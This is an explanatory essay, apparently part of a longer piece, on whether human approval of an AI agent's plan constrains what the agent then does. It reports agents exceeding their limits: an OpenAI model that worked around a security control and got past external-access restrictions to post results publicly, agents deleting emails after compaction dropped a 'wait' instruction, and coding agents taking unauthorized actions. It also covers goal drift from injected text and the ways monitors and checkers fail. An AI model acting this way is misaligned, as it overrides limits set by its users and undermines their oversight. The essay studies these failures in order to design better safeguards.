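
Approving a plan protects the manager only if she would notice a mistake in it. People were already arguing about this in 2012, before any AI could have compiled her report.

### AI that recommends and AI that acts

In May of that year, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of very advanced AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he argued that it had neglected the difference between an agent and a tool. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows it to a person, along with its likely results and some good alternatives. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which displays the best-scoring route and leaves the driver free to change the settings or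 ignore the route.

Karnofsky argued that programmers could build very capable AI in the same way, because calculating and executing are separate steps in most software and programmers can leave out the executing step. He saw no reason to expect a system that only displays its calculation to trick the reader, since it would have no aim of its own to advance. He also thought people could eventually stop checking some of the system's proposals for collecting data, once those steps had clearly worked as intended.

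Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, granted that such a design might be the best one but doubted that people could judge what it recommended. If a user asks a chess computer why she should move a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible moves. If a system recommends a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, she can't tell by reading it whether the resulting protein would fold correctly. Requiring plans that people can understand may also lead the system to choose explanations for their effect on the reader.

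Yudkowsky also pointed out that most software runs without asking for human approval. A car adjusts its fuel mix without the driver's input, because her advice would take too much effort to get or add too little. He had tried to work out exactly what a human achieves by approving an AI's suggestion, and admitted that he hadn't got far.

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence described a "genie", a system that carries out one command and then waits for the next. It could show the user a preview of the outcome and wait for her consent before acting. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's notes on the book, points out that a preview of a complicated future has to be a summary, so the system must know which details might bother the user. If it is wrong about her values and doesn't know how, it may leave out the details she would have objected to. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* similarly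 notes that such a system can ask the user about an ambiguity only if it recognizes one.

Karnofsky and Bostrom were writing about systems far more powerful than an office agent. The manager can understand every line of a five-step plan for a revenue report. But such a plan mostly lists steps, and they wanted the person to see the results too. "Email the report to the department heads" looks right even if the mailing list is out of date. If the plan showed the ten addresses, she would have a chance to notice.

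### Trust in plans that looked right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge plans they can easily read. In the study, 248 online participants used an assistant that planned and carried out six everyday tasks in a simulation. Three of the assistant's plans had flaws and three were correct.

The researchers split the participants into four groups of about 60. The first could not change anything, the second could edit the plan, the third could check and correct each action as the assistant worked, and the fourth could do both. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far behind current models, so its success rates are out of date. The way people respond to an assistant's plans may have changed less.

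Participants said whether they trusted that carrying out the plan could produce a correct outcome. These are the results for the group that could not intervene:

| Task | Plan | People who trusted the plan | Runs with a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Paying a credit card debt | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Booking a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Setting alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
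| Booking flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

Participants' trust was high for every plan and had little to do with whether the run succeeded. The currency plan could not have worked because it put both exchanges into one step. The software turned each main step into a single action, so one exchange never happened. A tutorial had explained this rule, yet about nine in ten participants trusted the plan.

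He and colleagues call trust "calibrated" if a person trusts a fully correct plan or distrusts a flawed one. Only 3 to 27 percent of participants, depending on the task and group, distrusted the flawed plans. Across all six tasks, trust was calibrated about 50 percent of the time, which is also what someone would score by trusting every plan. The researchers suggest that the flawed plans misled people because they had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the task required.

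The measure counts people who trusted the credit card plan as poorly calibrated because the researchers had rated the plan as flawed. But trusting it was reasonable, since it led to a correct result in 78 percent of runs. The measure also counts people who trusted the trip plan as well calibrated, even though almost every run failed. That plan was correct, but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request.

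A correct plan therefore did not guarantee a correct result. Across the study, 717 runs had a top-rated plan, and 235 of them still failed. In about half of these failures, the assistant chose the right action but got a detail wrong, and in most of the others it failed to produce a usable action. Current agents should make far fewer of these errors, but the manager would still be wrong to treat a good plan as proof of a good report.

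### Editing the plan and checking the actions

People who could edit the plans were no better at judging them. Of the 121 people in the two editing groups, 104 changed at least one plan, but the average quality of the plans fell slightly, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7 on a five-point scale.

Letting participants edit the plan raised the success rate for the currency exchanges from zero to between 10 and 13 percent, mostly because a few people split the faulty step in two. But editing made the correct plans worse. For the alarms, the success rate fell from 89–95 percent to 75–82 percent.

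The editing tools may have contributed. Participants deleted steps 394 times and added them 183 times, and deleting a step also removed everything listed under it. Some wanted an undo button, and one complained that the plans were "far too detailed". The assistant relied on those details, such as the time of an alarm, so a participant who shortened a plan to make it readable could easily have broken it.

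Checking each action helped most with the trip to Japan, where the success rate rose from 3–6 percent to 22–23 percent because participants could reject an unsuitable itinerary when the assistant selected it. They couldn't have found that error by reading the plan. He and colleagues conclude that involving people during the run helped more consistently than involving them in planning, although the trip was the only task with a statistically significant improvement.

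Checking actions didn't help with the currency exchanges if the participant couldn't also edit the plan. She might notice that the second exchange was missing, but the plan had no step for it and she couldn't add one after the run had started.

People who edited plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and they were less confident about the plans. Their lower confidence was of little use because it mostly didn't make them distrust the flawed plans in particular.

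The participants had less reason to be careful than the manager does. No real money was at stake, and they earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. They were also checking plans against someone else's request. The manager knows her company, so she might notice a wrong database that an outsider would miss. But she also knows what she meant by "quarter", and may read that meaning into the plan without checking which dates the agent will use.

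### A plan mode for spreadsheets

In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), Kumar, Dutta and colleagues at Microsoft studied people working on requests that left them more freedom. They built a prototype plan mode for an Excel agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tested it with 24 regular spreadsheet users in February 2026.

They had first given one agent the instructions for both planning and acting, but it sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet while planning, or to change the plan while carrying it out. They therefore built two agents that shared a conversation history. The planning agent could read the workbook but had no tools for editing it. The acting agent could read the plan and mark steps as done, but it couldn't rewrite them.

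The planning agent asked questions if a request was ambiguous, then wrote a plan of at most seven steps, with one sentence per step and no low-level technical details. Users answered in the chat and could ignore any question. The agent was not supposed to repeat an ignored question. If it needed the answer, it made an assumption and included it in the plan, where the user could see it.

Each participant did one task with plan mode and a similar one with an agent that started work immediately. Half created a personal budget and a schedule. The others used large tables of data to choose a vacation and a movie. They had about 15 minutes per task, with a limit of 20 minutes.

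| Average per task | With plan mode | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 10.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Messages from the user | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Of these, messages to refine the spreadsheet | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| New requirements the user mentioned | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Text generated by the model | 11,000 tokens | 17,000 tokens |

Planning led participants to state more of their requirements early in the task. Only 14 percent of requirements came after the agent had edited the spreadsheet, compared with 41 percent without plan mode. Participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, and those answers contained 44 percent of all the requirements they expressed. The questions also prompted participants to add detail to requirements they had already mentioned.

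Only 7 percent of new requirements came up after participants saw a plan, compared with 37 percent in answers to questions. Ten of the 24 participants changed the first plan in any way, two edited its text directly, and six ran only part of it first. Still, 14 spoke favorably about being able to edit or rearrange the steps. Kumar and colleagues argue that the option gave people a sense of control even if they didn't use it.

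The finished workbooks differed little with and without plan mode. Budgets made without it had more tables (a median of 10.5, against 4.5 with it) but only slightly more kinds of content. For the vacation and movie tasks, participants filtered and sorted by about the same number of columns either way.

Participants refined their spreadsheets less when they used plan mode, and Kumar and colleagues suggest this is because planning helped them build spreadsheets closer to their goals. The participants' own ratings don't support this. With plan mode, 19 said the spreadsheet was what they were aiming for and 22 were very satisfied with it. Without plan mode, the numbers were 20 and 23.

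Participants nevertheless preferred plan mode on most questions about creativity and working with the agent, especially for creating a budget or schedule. The nine who gave the most requirements at the start of their tasks enjoyed the immediate agent more, as did some who liked to work by trying things out. One said that without plan mode, "You can just change your mind on the fly."

The researchers note that the study was small, the tasks were short, and almost none of the participants had used a spreadsheet agent before. Plan mode also had unfamiliar buttons, so participants got a longer introduction to it, which may have affected their preferences. Microsoft has since released a plan mode in Excel based on the findings.

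These participants also stayed at the screen throughout. If the first budget was wrong, they could fix it in a minute or two, so the extra planning time saved them little. A manager who starts a run in the evening and finds the wrong report in the morning has lost a night, and would probably value one fewer round of corrections much more.

### Approval without changes

The 14 people who left the first Excel plan unchanged may not have missed any errors. The researchers planted no errors in the plans, and participants had usually answered questions about their preferences before they saw a plan. A plan that reflected those answers might have needed no changes.

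Data from real use is similarly hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans. That is close to the 42 percent of Excel participants who changed theirs, so people probably don't approve plans purely by reflex. But the figure doesn't show whether the rejected plans were the faulty ones, and participants in the study by He and colleagues made many edits without getting better at judging plans.

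A better test would be to give people plans for their own work, hide a known error in some of them, and count how many people find it. Anthropic's test with a planted dangerous command was similar but covered single actions. In a plan, the hidden error could be a wrong assumption about which quarter to use.

Kumar and colleagues raise the possibility of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests. Their participants answered most of the questions and usually kept the plan. The agent may therefore have determined which parts of the budget people thought about. A person who answers five questions about expense categories can feel that she has specified her budget carefully, even if the agent never asked whether it should cover a month or a year.

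### Helping people check assumptions

To counter this, Kumar and colleagues suggest questions that make users think about the task as well as collect their preferences. They cite work by Drosos and colleagues, in which forms generated for each request helped people reflect on their own assumptions, and by Danry and colleagues, who found that people think more critically when an AI phrases its explanations as questions. They also mention *cognitive forcing functions*, which are features that make people think before they accept a suggestion. They did not test any of these in their plan mode.

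In the revenue example, the plan might include the line "total the revenue for the quarter". The manager would probably approve it without much thought. If the agent instead asked whether the quarter should end on 30 April, she would have to compare that date with the one she wanted. The question takes a few seconds to answer, but it helps only if the agent picks the right assumption to ask about. Ten such questions in every plan might also cause the same fatigue as permission prompts.

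He and colleagues propose showing the predicted action next to each step while the user is still editing the plan. In their experiment, this could have shown users that a step calling for two currency exchanges would produce only one. They also suggest letting the agent do a trial run in a simulation, so that the user can review both the plan and the simulated result before deciding whether to step in.

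A trial run would come close to the preview that Bostrom described. The manager could look at the finished report and the list of recipients before anything was sent, instead of imagining them from five lines of text, but she would have to come back to read them. Some work is also harder to simulate. An office agent can easily prepare an email without sending it, but it can't simulate how a customer will reply.

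### The dispute over whether plan modes are still useful

By September 2026, at least one developer who had built a product around planning no longer thought plan modes were the right approach. *Plan mode is dead* (Nadeem, 2026) describes building Nuanced, a desktop coding app in which users talked through an idea, settled open decisions and agreed on a lasting written plan before the agent wrote any code. Early users had little interest in the plan.

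According to Nadeem, a plan gives the agent precise instructions and helps people understand what they are building. Nadeem thinks the need for precise instructions is quickly becoming obsolete because newer models can explore a project and make sensible assumptions. A model doesn't have to ask the user about decisions it can reliably make alone. Nadeem thinks helping people understand what they are building matters more than ever, but that a plan mode is the wrong way to do it, especially for someone running several agents at once.

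One reason people miss errors in a plan is that they don't read it closely. Nuanced's plans were long, and Nadeem found that "no one wants to read AI-generated text". The company added a guided tour of the important parts, but this put more text on the screen. Nadeem came to wonder what purpose the full plan served if users needed a shorter version to understand it.

The other reason is that the app made users finish thinking before they started building. They had to answer questions, then review, revise and approve a plan before they saw any code. Nadeem argues that in practice, people understand part of a problem, try something, and learn from the result what to ask next.

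Nadeem's account covers one product and gives no usage figures, and the app may have failed for other reasons. But other evidence supports parts of it. The Excel workbooks were about as good without a plan as with one, and the participants who liked to refine their spreadsheets as they went had the same complaint about planning first. In Liu and colleagues' tests, models that wrote a plan for themselves did not complete more tasks on their first attempt.

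The strongest reason to keep plans is that they can bring out information a model can't work out from the project. Better models will probably find the right database more often, but they can't learn from any file that the manager wants to see the report before her colleagues do. Clarifying questions can bring out some of this information without a plan, and in the Excel study they brought out most of it. But a few new requirements came up only after participants had read the plan, and some of these may be ones that no question would have uncovered.

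The complaint about length is easier to address. The Excel prototype limited plans to seven sentences, and its participants mostly liked planning. A short plan can leave out a detail that matters, such as the age of a mailing list, so it would help to choose sentences that cover what could go wrong. For the revenue report, the manager needs to read the dates, the data source and the names of the recipients, but not the line about putting figures into a template.

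Nadeem's preference for learning by building suits a developer who stays at the computer and can undo what the agent has done. It suits an overnight run less well, because the developer may see only one result per day. For the revenue report, the manager could work this way up to a point by letting the agent draft the figures and correcting them as she reads, but she can't use trial and error for the email.

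## Why actions depart from an approved plan

Even if a manager reads the plan carefully and finds nothing wrong with it, she can't be sure she will get the report it describes. After she approves it, the agent chooses every action itself, and approval rarely restricts those actions to what the plan says.

### Measuring how closely an agent follows a plan

A reviewer can use the record of a run to count the planned steps the agent completed, the actions the plan didn't cover, and the actions that the plan or the user ruled out. Combining these counts into a single score can be misleading, because an unplanned action may be what the user wanted, and completing every planned step doesn't make up for a forbidden action.

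Suppose the approved plan for the revenue report has five steps: query the billing database, total the revenue by department, check the totals against last quarter's, fill in the template, and email the report. The manager has also told the agent to stay out of the payroll database. In one possible run, the agent completes all five steps and also excludes some duplicate invoices from the total, which the manager would welcome. In another, it completes all five steps but opens the payroll database to look up each salesperson's department. In a third, it skips the check against last quarter's totals.

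Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, propose a way to score such runs. They assign each action to a phase of the work and calculate three numbers:

$$\text{PPC}=\frac{\text{planned phases that occur}}{\text{planned phases}}\qquad \text{POC}=\frac{\text{planned phases that occur in the right order}}{\text{planned phases}}$$

$$\text{PPF}=\frac{\text{planned phases}}{\text{planned phases}+\text{unplanned kinds of phase that occur}}$$

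PPC (plan phase compliance) falls when the agent skips something, POC (plan order compliance) also falls when it does things in the wrong order, and PPF (plan phase fidelity) falls when it adds something. The overall score is the cube root of their product. If each step of the revenue plan counts as a phase, the three runs score as follows:

| Run | PPC | POC | PPF | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
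| All five steps, and leaves out duplicates | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| All five steps, and opens the payroll database | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Skips the check | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.86 |

The helpful correction and the forbidden lookup get the same score, and both score higher than the run that only left out a check. The score also counts each unplanned kind of phase once, however often it occurs, so a hundred payroll queries lower the score no more than one does. Liu and colleagues advise against maximizing compliance, because an agent may have good reasons to adapt a plan.

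Tests therefore need to count forbidden actions separately, but many don't. According to *SNARE* (2026), a study of coding agents that exceed their authorization, benchmarks that measure only task completion treat such side effects as part of a successful run.

A scorer also has to decide which version of the plan to use. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a language model judges how well an agent followed its plan, and an agent that had to replan is counted as fully adherent if it follows the revised plan exactly. That is reasonable for testing whether an agent does what it set out to do. But if the agent revised the plan while the manager was in a meeting, she never agreed to the new version. A scorer measuring adherence to an approved plan has to use the text she originally approved, unless she also approved the revision.

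### Plan compliance in coding agents

Liu and colleagues applied their measures to SWE-agent, a coding agent that can run on different models. Its standard plan for repairing software has four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and check the fix with tests. They ran the agent with four models, mainly on 497 real software problems. In other versions, they removed the plan, changed its phases or their order, or repeated it to the agent every five steps. They examined 21,120 runs in total.

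The models departed from the plan in different ways. Devstral-small usually completed all four phases in order but also did other work. DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing, with a PPF of 0.99, but often skipped phases or did them out of order. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproducing the bug when the problem was easy, and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least.

The plan still helped, since every model solved fewer problems without it and regular reminders increased the number solved. It is less clear whether following the plan more closely within a run also helped. With two of the models, successful runs followed the plan significantly more closely than failed runs did, but with GPT-5 mini, failed runs followed it slightly more closely, perhaps because the model relied on the plan more when a problem was hard.

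Removing a step from the plan didn't reliably stop the agent from doing it. When Liu and colleagues left out the reproduction phase, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still often reproduced the bug, although less consistently than with no plan at all. In its successful runs, Devstral-small had a PPF of 0.53, which means it did almost three unplanned kinds of work in addition to the three planned phases. Liu and colleagues attribute this to workflows the models learned in training. If office agents behave similarly, a manager who deletes the line about emailing the report can't be sure that the agent won't send it, so she would do better to forbid it explicitly.

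The study shows that a written plan can influence an agent's actions without the agent always following it. But these plans were part of the agent's standing instructions, no person approved them, and the models are weaker than current leading ones, so the study doesn't show how often a current agent departs from a plan its user has approved.

### When the plan is too general

The last step of the revenue plan is to email the report to the department heads. Suppose one department has no head and a deputy is running it. It's unclear from the plan whether the deputy should get the report. The agent can claim to have followed the plan whether or not it includes the deputy, even if the manager would have objected to its choice.

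Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare this kind of problem to incomplete contracting, which economists and lawyers have long studied. A complete contract would specify what to do in every possible situation, but in practice nobody can write one. People can't foresee every situation, and working out the ones they can foresee may not be worth the effort. Some conditions are also too hard to describe clearly or to verify afterwards. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what should happen if a hurricane destroys the crop.

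Contracts work anyway because law and custom supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who earns money for each box she carries across a room. If a vase appears in her path, she walks around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over.

The vase example was about the rewards that designers give AI systems, and it predates today's agents. Current language models have learned a great deal about human customs from text and would probably avoid the vase. But the terms missing from a plan are often specific to one organization. In one company, a deputy automatically gets whatever the head would get, while in another, only heads may see revenue figures. An agent can't work out from general knowledge which rule applies where it is working.

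Current agents also seem to depend heavily on explicit wording. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu (2026) gave coding agents harmless tasks and checked whether they took unauthorized actions. Some prompts stated what the agent was authorized to do, while otherwise identical prompts did not. Removing the statement raised Claude Code's rate of unauthorized behavior from 0 to 17.1 percent. Qu concludes that the statement had let the agent follow the wording without working out the limits from the task. An approved plan that lists only steps may have much the same effect as leaving out the statement.

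### When the work uncovers new facts

The late refunds in the billing database are a different kind of problem, because nobody knew about them when the manager approved the plan. If the agent follows the plan literally, it reports revenue that the company has since refunded, but if it subtracts the refunds, it makes a decision that the manager should have made.

Contract writers have a standard answer, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call "planned renegotiation". The parties deliberately leave some terms open and agree on them later, when they expect to know more. Re-approval works the same way for a plan, if the manager is available. Contracts can also leave gaps for a third party, such as a court, to fill. The reviewing classifier can't fill the gap for the refunds, because it checks for dangerous actions and neither total is dangerous.

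Following the plan is sometimes a mistake. Liu and colleagues found between 4 and 16 problems per model that the agent consistently solved without the plan but not with it. In the cases they examined, the plan required a test that reproduced the bug, but the model wrote a faulty one, then kept changing the code and failing the test. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and wrote a correct fix. The models may have seen some of the solutions in training, so these cases don't prove that skipping the test was good judgment. But an agent that had noticed the faulty test would have served its user better by departing from the plan.

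The planned approach also became less useful as the work got harder. On 31 harder problems, plan compliance fell by 13 percent on average. Agents often gave up early on reproducing the bug, and some spent most of the run searching and changing code and never reached the final check.

### When a limit drops out of the record

An agent can also depart from a plan because the relevant instruction didn't make it into the summary after context compaction.

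After reports that an agent had deleted a user's email, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Lost in Context Compaction* whether an agent would still follow an instruction to wait once its context had been compacted into a summary. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, to suggest emails for deletion, and added "don't act until I tell you to." In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction. After compaction, it received a message that prompted it to continue but didn't authorize any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions. In one of those 30, the summary had described the task as deleting promotional email and spam, rather than suggesting emails to delete.

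The instruction survived compaction in 25 of 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8 percent). It deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was lost (37 percent), so losing the instruction made a violation much more likely. Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The summary's description of the task may still have influenced the agent in those 13 sessions.

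In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found a similar pattern with seven models. Each session began with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. After a stretch of unrelated work, the agent was asked to do something that would break the rule. With the full record available, no model broke a rule. After the record was compacted into a summary, the models broke rules in 30 percent of sessions. In a sample of 81 sessions with compaction, the agents never broke a rule that was still in the summary, but they broke 40 percent of the rules that the summary had left out.

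Violations also rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organization, but by only 6 for general safety rules, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models tend to follow the general rules even if nobody states them. An instruction like "Show me the report before you send it" is closer to an organization's own rule, because emailing a report to colleagues wouldn't look wrong without it.

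Chen used very short summaries, which probably exaggerated the effect. Violations fell from 28 to 7 percent when the limit rose from 15 words to 300. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested more realistic conditions in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. They had leading models rebuild existing programs from scratch, under three rules against cheating. They explicitly asked for each summary to include constraints that should persist, but the first summary still omitted about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth about two. Each summary builds on the one before it, so an omitted rule rarely comes back. Averaged across all summaries, Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5 rules and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7.

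Salle and colleagues also extracted 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction in 44 real coding sessions. The next summary dropped 6.2 percent of the instructions about which features to build, but 36.8 percent of those about what not to do or touch. The researchers suggest that summaries tend to keep whatever the agent needs to continue the task. An agent that forgets what it is building can also look at its own files.

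Once the agent has filled half the revenue report template with figures for the fiscal quarter, it can recover that choice by opening the file. But the file doesn't record the limit that the manager wants to see the report first. If she typed that only in the conversation, summarizing the conversation can remove the only copy.

Anthropic warns that in Claude Code, both the agent and the classifier that reviews its actions can lose the limit. The agent could then try to send the email when the classifier no longer has the instruction that should block it.

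Compaction doesn't explain every broken rule. In the experiments by Salle and colleagues, cheating began before the first compaction, when the agents still had all three rules. The researchers also forced compaction much earlier than usual. Models with a million-token context window would rarely have needed it on these tasks, even though the runs could last for hours. A 20-action revenue report would probably never trigger it unless the agent read thousands of invoices.

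### When the agent pursues the goal past its limits

An agent can also break an instruction that is still in its record because following it would keep the agent from finishing the task. Suppose the second step of the plan requires salespeople's departments, but the billing records list only the salespeople. The payroll database has the departments, and the agent may have access to it, but the manager told it to stay out. The agent should stop and ask her, but if it puts finishing the report first, it may open payroll anyway.

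OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this kind of persistence in a model the company trained to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain an agent's actions. The new model often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside the sandbox.

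In one case, a model was asked to solve a problem that other systems had already solved. It noticed that their solutions were private and tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's servers. When a security control blocked its first attempt, it worked around the control. It described this openly in its comments to the user, so it had not overlooked or forgotten the control.

OpenAI concludes that each step of a long autonomous run can look acceptable even when the steps together lead to something nobody would approve. Anyone who compares actions with a plan one at a time faces the same problem. Looking up a salesperson's department, saving a list of names and joining two tables might each pass as part of totaling revenue by department. A reviewer would have to look at them together to see that the agent has used payroll data.

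How readily the product lets an agent continue may also matter. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of security research, compares the agent products in Qu's experiment. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which let agents act fairly freely, had substantially higher rates of unrequested actions than OpenHands, which asks before continuing. The products also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that asking caused the lower rate.

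### When text found during the work redirects the agent

Agents read instructions that didn't come from the user. The template for the revenue report might contain an old note to send the finished file to an outside auditor. That may have been correct last quarter, but the approved plan lists only the department heads as recipients. An agent that treats the note as part of its task will send confidential figures outside the company, even though nobody intended to mislead it. An attacker could also plant a similar note.

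OpenAI reports that a long-running model had conflicting instructions while taking part in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a method that led to a significant improvement. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but under the contest's instructions, participants were supposed to submit them through the code-sharing site GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions and got past restrictions on external access to post its result publicly.

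OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several other participants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries. Because of this and other incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It restored limited access after adding safeguards. OpenAI had also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and that training could improve this.

In this case, a model broke a limit it was given before it started. OpenAI doesn't mention an approved plan, so the incident doesn't test plan approval. But if the model disobeyed a direct instruction about where to post, a limit that an approved plan only implies is unlikely to be more reliable.

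Text that an agent reads can also shift its goal gradually. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models manage a simulated stock portfolio with a goal such as maximizing profits or minimizing emissions. The models then received news articles and stakeholder emails that favored the opposite goal but contained no direct instruction to switch. All four models drifted to some extent. Stating the original goal more forcefully reduced the drift, and the best agent kept almost entirely to its goal for over 100,000 tokens.

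Newer models did much better in *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026). Under similar pressure, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Several continued the drift, including Qwen3-235B and one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the original goal.

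Some products hand work from one model to another, as Gemini CLI does when a faster model carries out the plan. If the record shows the agent opening the payroll database without authorization, the next model may treat that access as normal. But the experiments used a record with a lot of drift, and a single unauthorized query might have much less effect.

An agent can also drift by leaving something undone. In another experiment, the agents had instructions to minimize emissions for a while and then maximize profits. When newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after the switch, most recognized the new goal and invested new money accordingly, but they failed to sell the old stocks. An agent that learns halfway through a report that the manager meant the fiscal quarter could similarly use the right dates for new figures but leave the old figures in place.

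The text that redirects an agent may appeal to good values. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested coding agents whose instructions conflicted with values such as privacy or security. When the surrounding text appealed to those values, the agents increasingly broke their instructions over time. Drift also tended to increase with the number of steps, though less consistently than with the appeals. In the revenue task, a comment in the database about protecting customer data might lead the agent to leave out a table that the manager had approved, and the department heads would get an incomplete report.

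### How small risks add up over a long run

Even if each action is very likely to follow the plan, a long run gives the agent many chances to depart from it. Suppose each of 400 actions had an independent 0.2 percent chance of an unnoticed departure. The chance that a run contained at least one would be

$$1-(1-0.002)^{400}\approx 0.55$$

or about 55 percent. For a 20-action revenue report, it would be about 4 percent. The 0.2 percent is invented, since none of these studies measured such a rate for approved plans.

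Independence is unrealistic because one departure often leads to others. If compaction removes the rule about payroll, the agent takes every later action without it. If the agent chooses the wrong quarter, each figure it calculates afterwards is wrong too. At the same rate, runs of 400 actions would still average 0.8 departures, but the departures would be concentrated in fewer runs. If they always came in groups of eight, only about one run in ten would contain any.

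The risk also varies between actions. An agent listing the tables in a database can hardly depart from the plan in a way that matters, but it can send the email to the wrong person, include the wrong table or send it before the manager has seen it. The average risk over all 20 actions could therefore be far lower than the risk for the email, the one action she can't undo.

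## Ways to make an approved plan binding

The email is the riskiest action in the run but one of the easiest to control, because the manager can name the ten recipients before the agent starts. How strictly her list binds the agent depends on how the product uses the approved plan. The list may stay in the conversation as text for the agent to follow. A second model may compare each action with the list, or ordinary software may block mail to any other address. In the strictest design, the plan is a program whose steps the model can't change once the program is running.

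The table shows how these designs do on two tests. In one, the agent tries to email somebody who isn't on the list. In the other, it emails the right people but uses the wrong quarter's figures, which it has permission to read and send.

| What the plan is | What enforces it | Stops an email to an unlisted person? | Stops the wrong quarter's figures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text for the agent to follow | Nothing outside the agent | Only if the model complies | Only if the plan gives the dates and the model complies |
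| A standard for a separate checker | A second model | Probably, if the plan names the recipients | Only if the plan gives the dates and the checker reads the query |
| Rules on tools, data, money and time | Software outside the model | Yes, if a rule lists the addresses and covers every way of sending | No, unless someone writes a rule about dates |
| A fixed program | The software that runs it | Yes, if the program contains the addresses | Only if the program contains the right dates |

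Nothing forbids the agent to use either set of figures, so a limit catches the wrong quarter only if somebody wrote down the dates.

### Text for the agent to follow

Developers like plans in plain language because users can understand them easily. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web and runs code, lists steps that the user can edit and starts only when she accepts them. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (*Magentic-UI*, 2025) considered writing the plan as a Python program, which would be more flexible, but decided that people would find it harder to understand.

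The drawback is that each sentence of the plan leaves the agent to fill in the details. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a single tool call. If the manager writes the ten addresses into the plan, the agent has a clearer instruction but could still fail to follow it.

### A checker that knows the task

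A separate checker needs something to compare the agent's actions with. Claude Code's reviewing classifier mostly checks for danger, and Anthropic doesn't describe it as comparing actions with an approved plan. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) includes an experiment with a checker that was given the task.

In the experiment, 113 people who don't work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11, and the other seven went beyond what anyone had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions. One group decided whether to approve each action. A second group decided only on the actions that a model had flagged after comparing each one with the task. A third group wrote their own rules before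 the day began.

The model flagged all seven unrequested actions, along with three that the task required. Participants then approved 46 percent of the unrequested ones, so those actions went through because of the approvals, not because the checker missed them. The script was short, so this result is weak evidence of how well such a checker would work elsewhere. Blocking every flagged action without asking would have stopped all seven unrequested actions, but also the three that participants needed.

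A checker that evaluates each action separately can also miss the combined effect of several harmless-looking actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links each request to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined consequences. An automatic checker would also need a record of those earlier actions.

### Rules outside the model

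Software can also block an action without relying on a model's judgment. In Claude Code, a *deny rule* names tools or actions to block. According to Anthropic, deny rules apply in every permission mode, even the one that skips nearly all other checks. A developer can also write a *hook*, a small program that inspects each tool call before it runs and can block it. For the revenue report, a hook could check the recipients of every email against the ten approved addresses. This limit is stored outside the conversation, so context compaction can't erase it.

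Such a rule covers only the routes its author thought of. In Anthropic's example, a rule against writing to a folder of secrets blocks the agent's file tools and common shell commands, but the agent can still write to the folder by running a script that opens files itself. To prevent that, the developer needs a sandbox that the operating system enforces. Similarly, a hook on the email tool wouldn't detect a script that sends the report through a website.

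In Claude Code, a list of permitted tools only determines which tools can run without a prompt, though developers can also mistake it for a limit. If a developer permits only reading but starts the agent in bypass mode, the agent can still edit files and run commands.

Budgets are simpler, because software can count money and minutes without understanding the task. A payment card with a $500 limit declines a larger purchase whatever the agent's reasons. But a hard stop can leave work half done. If the revenue agent runs out of time after emailing six of the ten department heads, the other four won't know that a report exists. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) instead treats accumulating cost as a reason to bring in a person.

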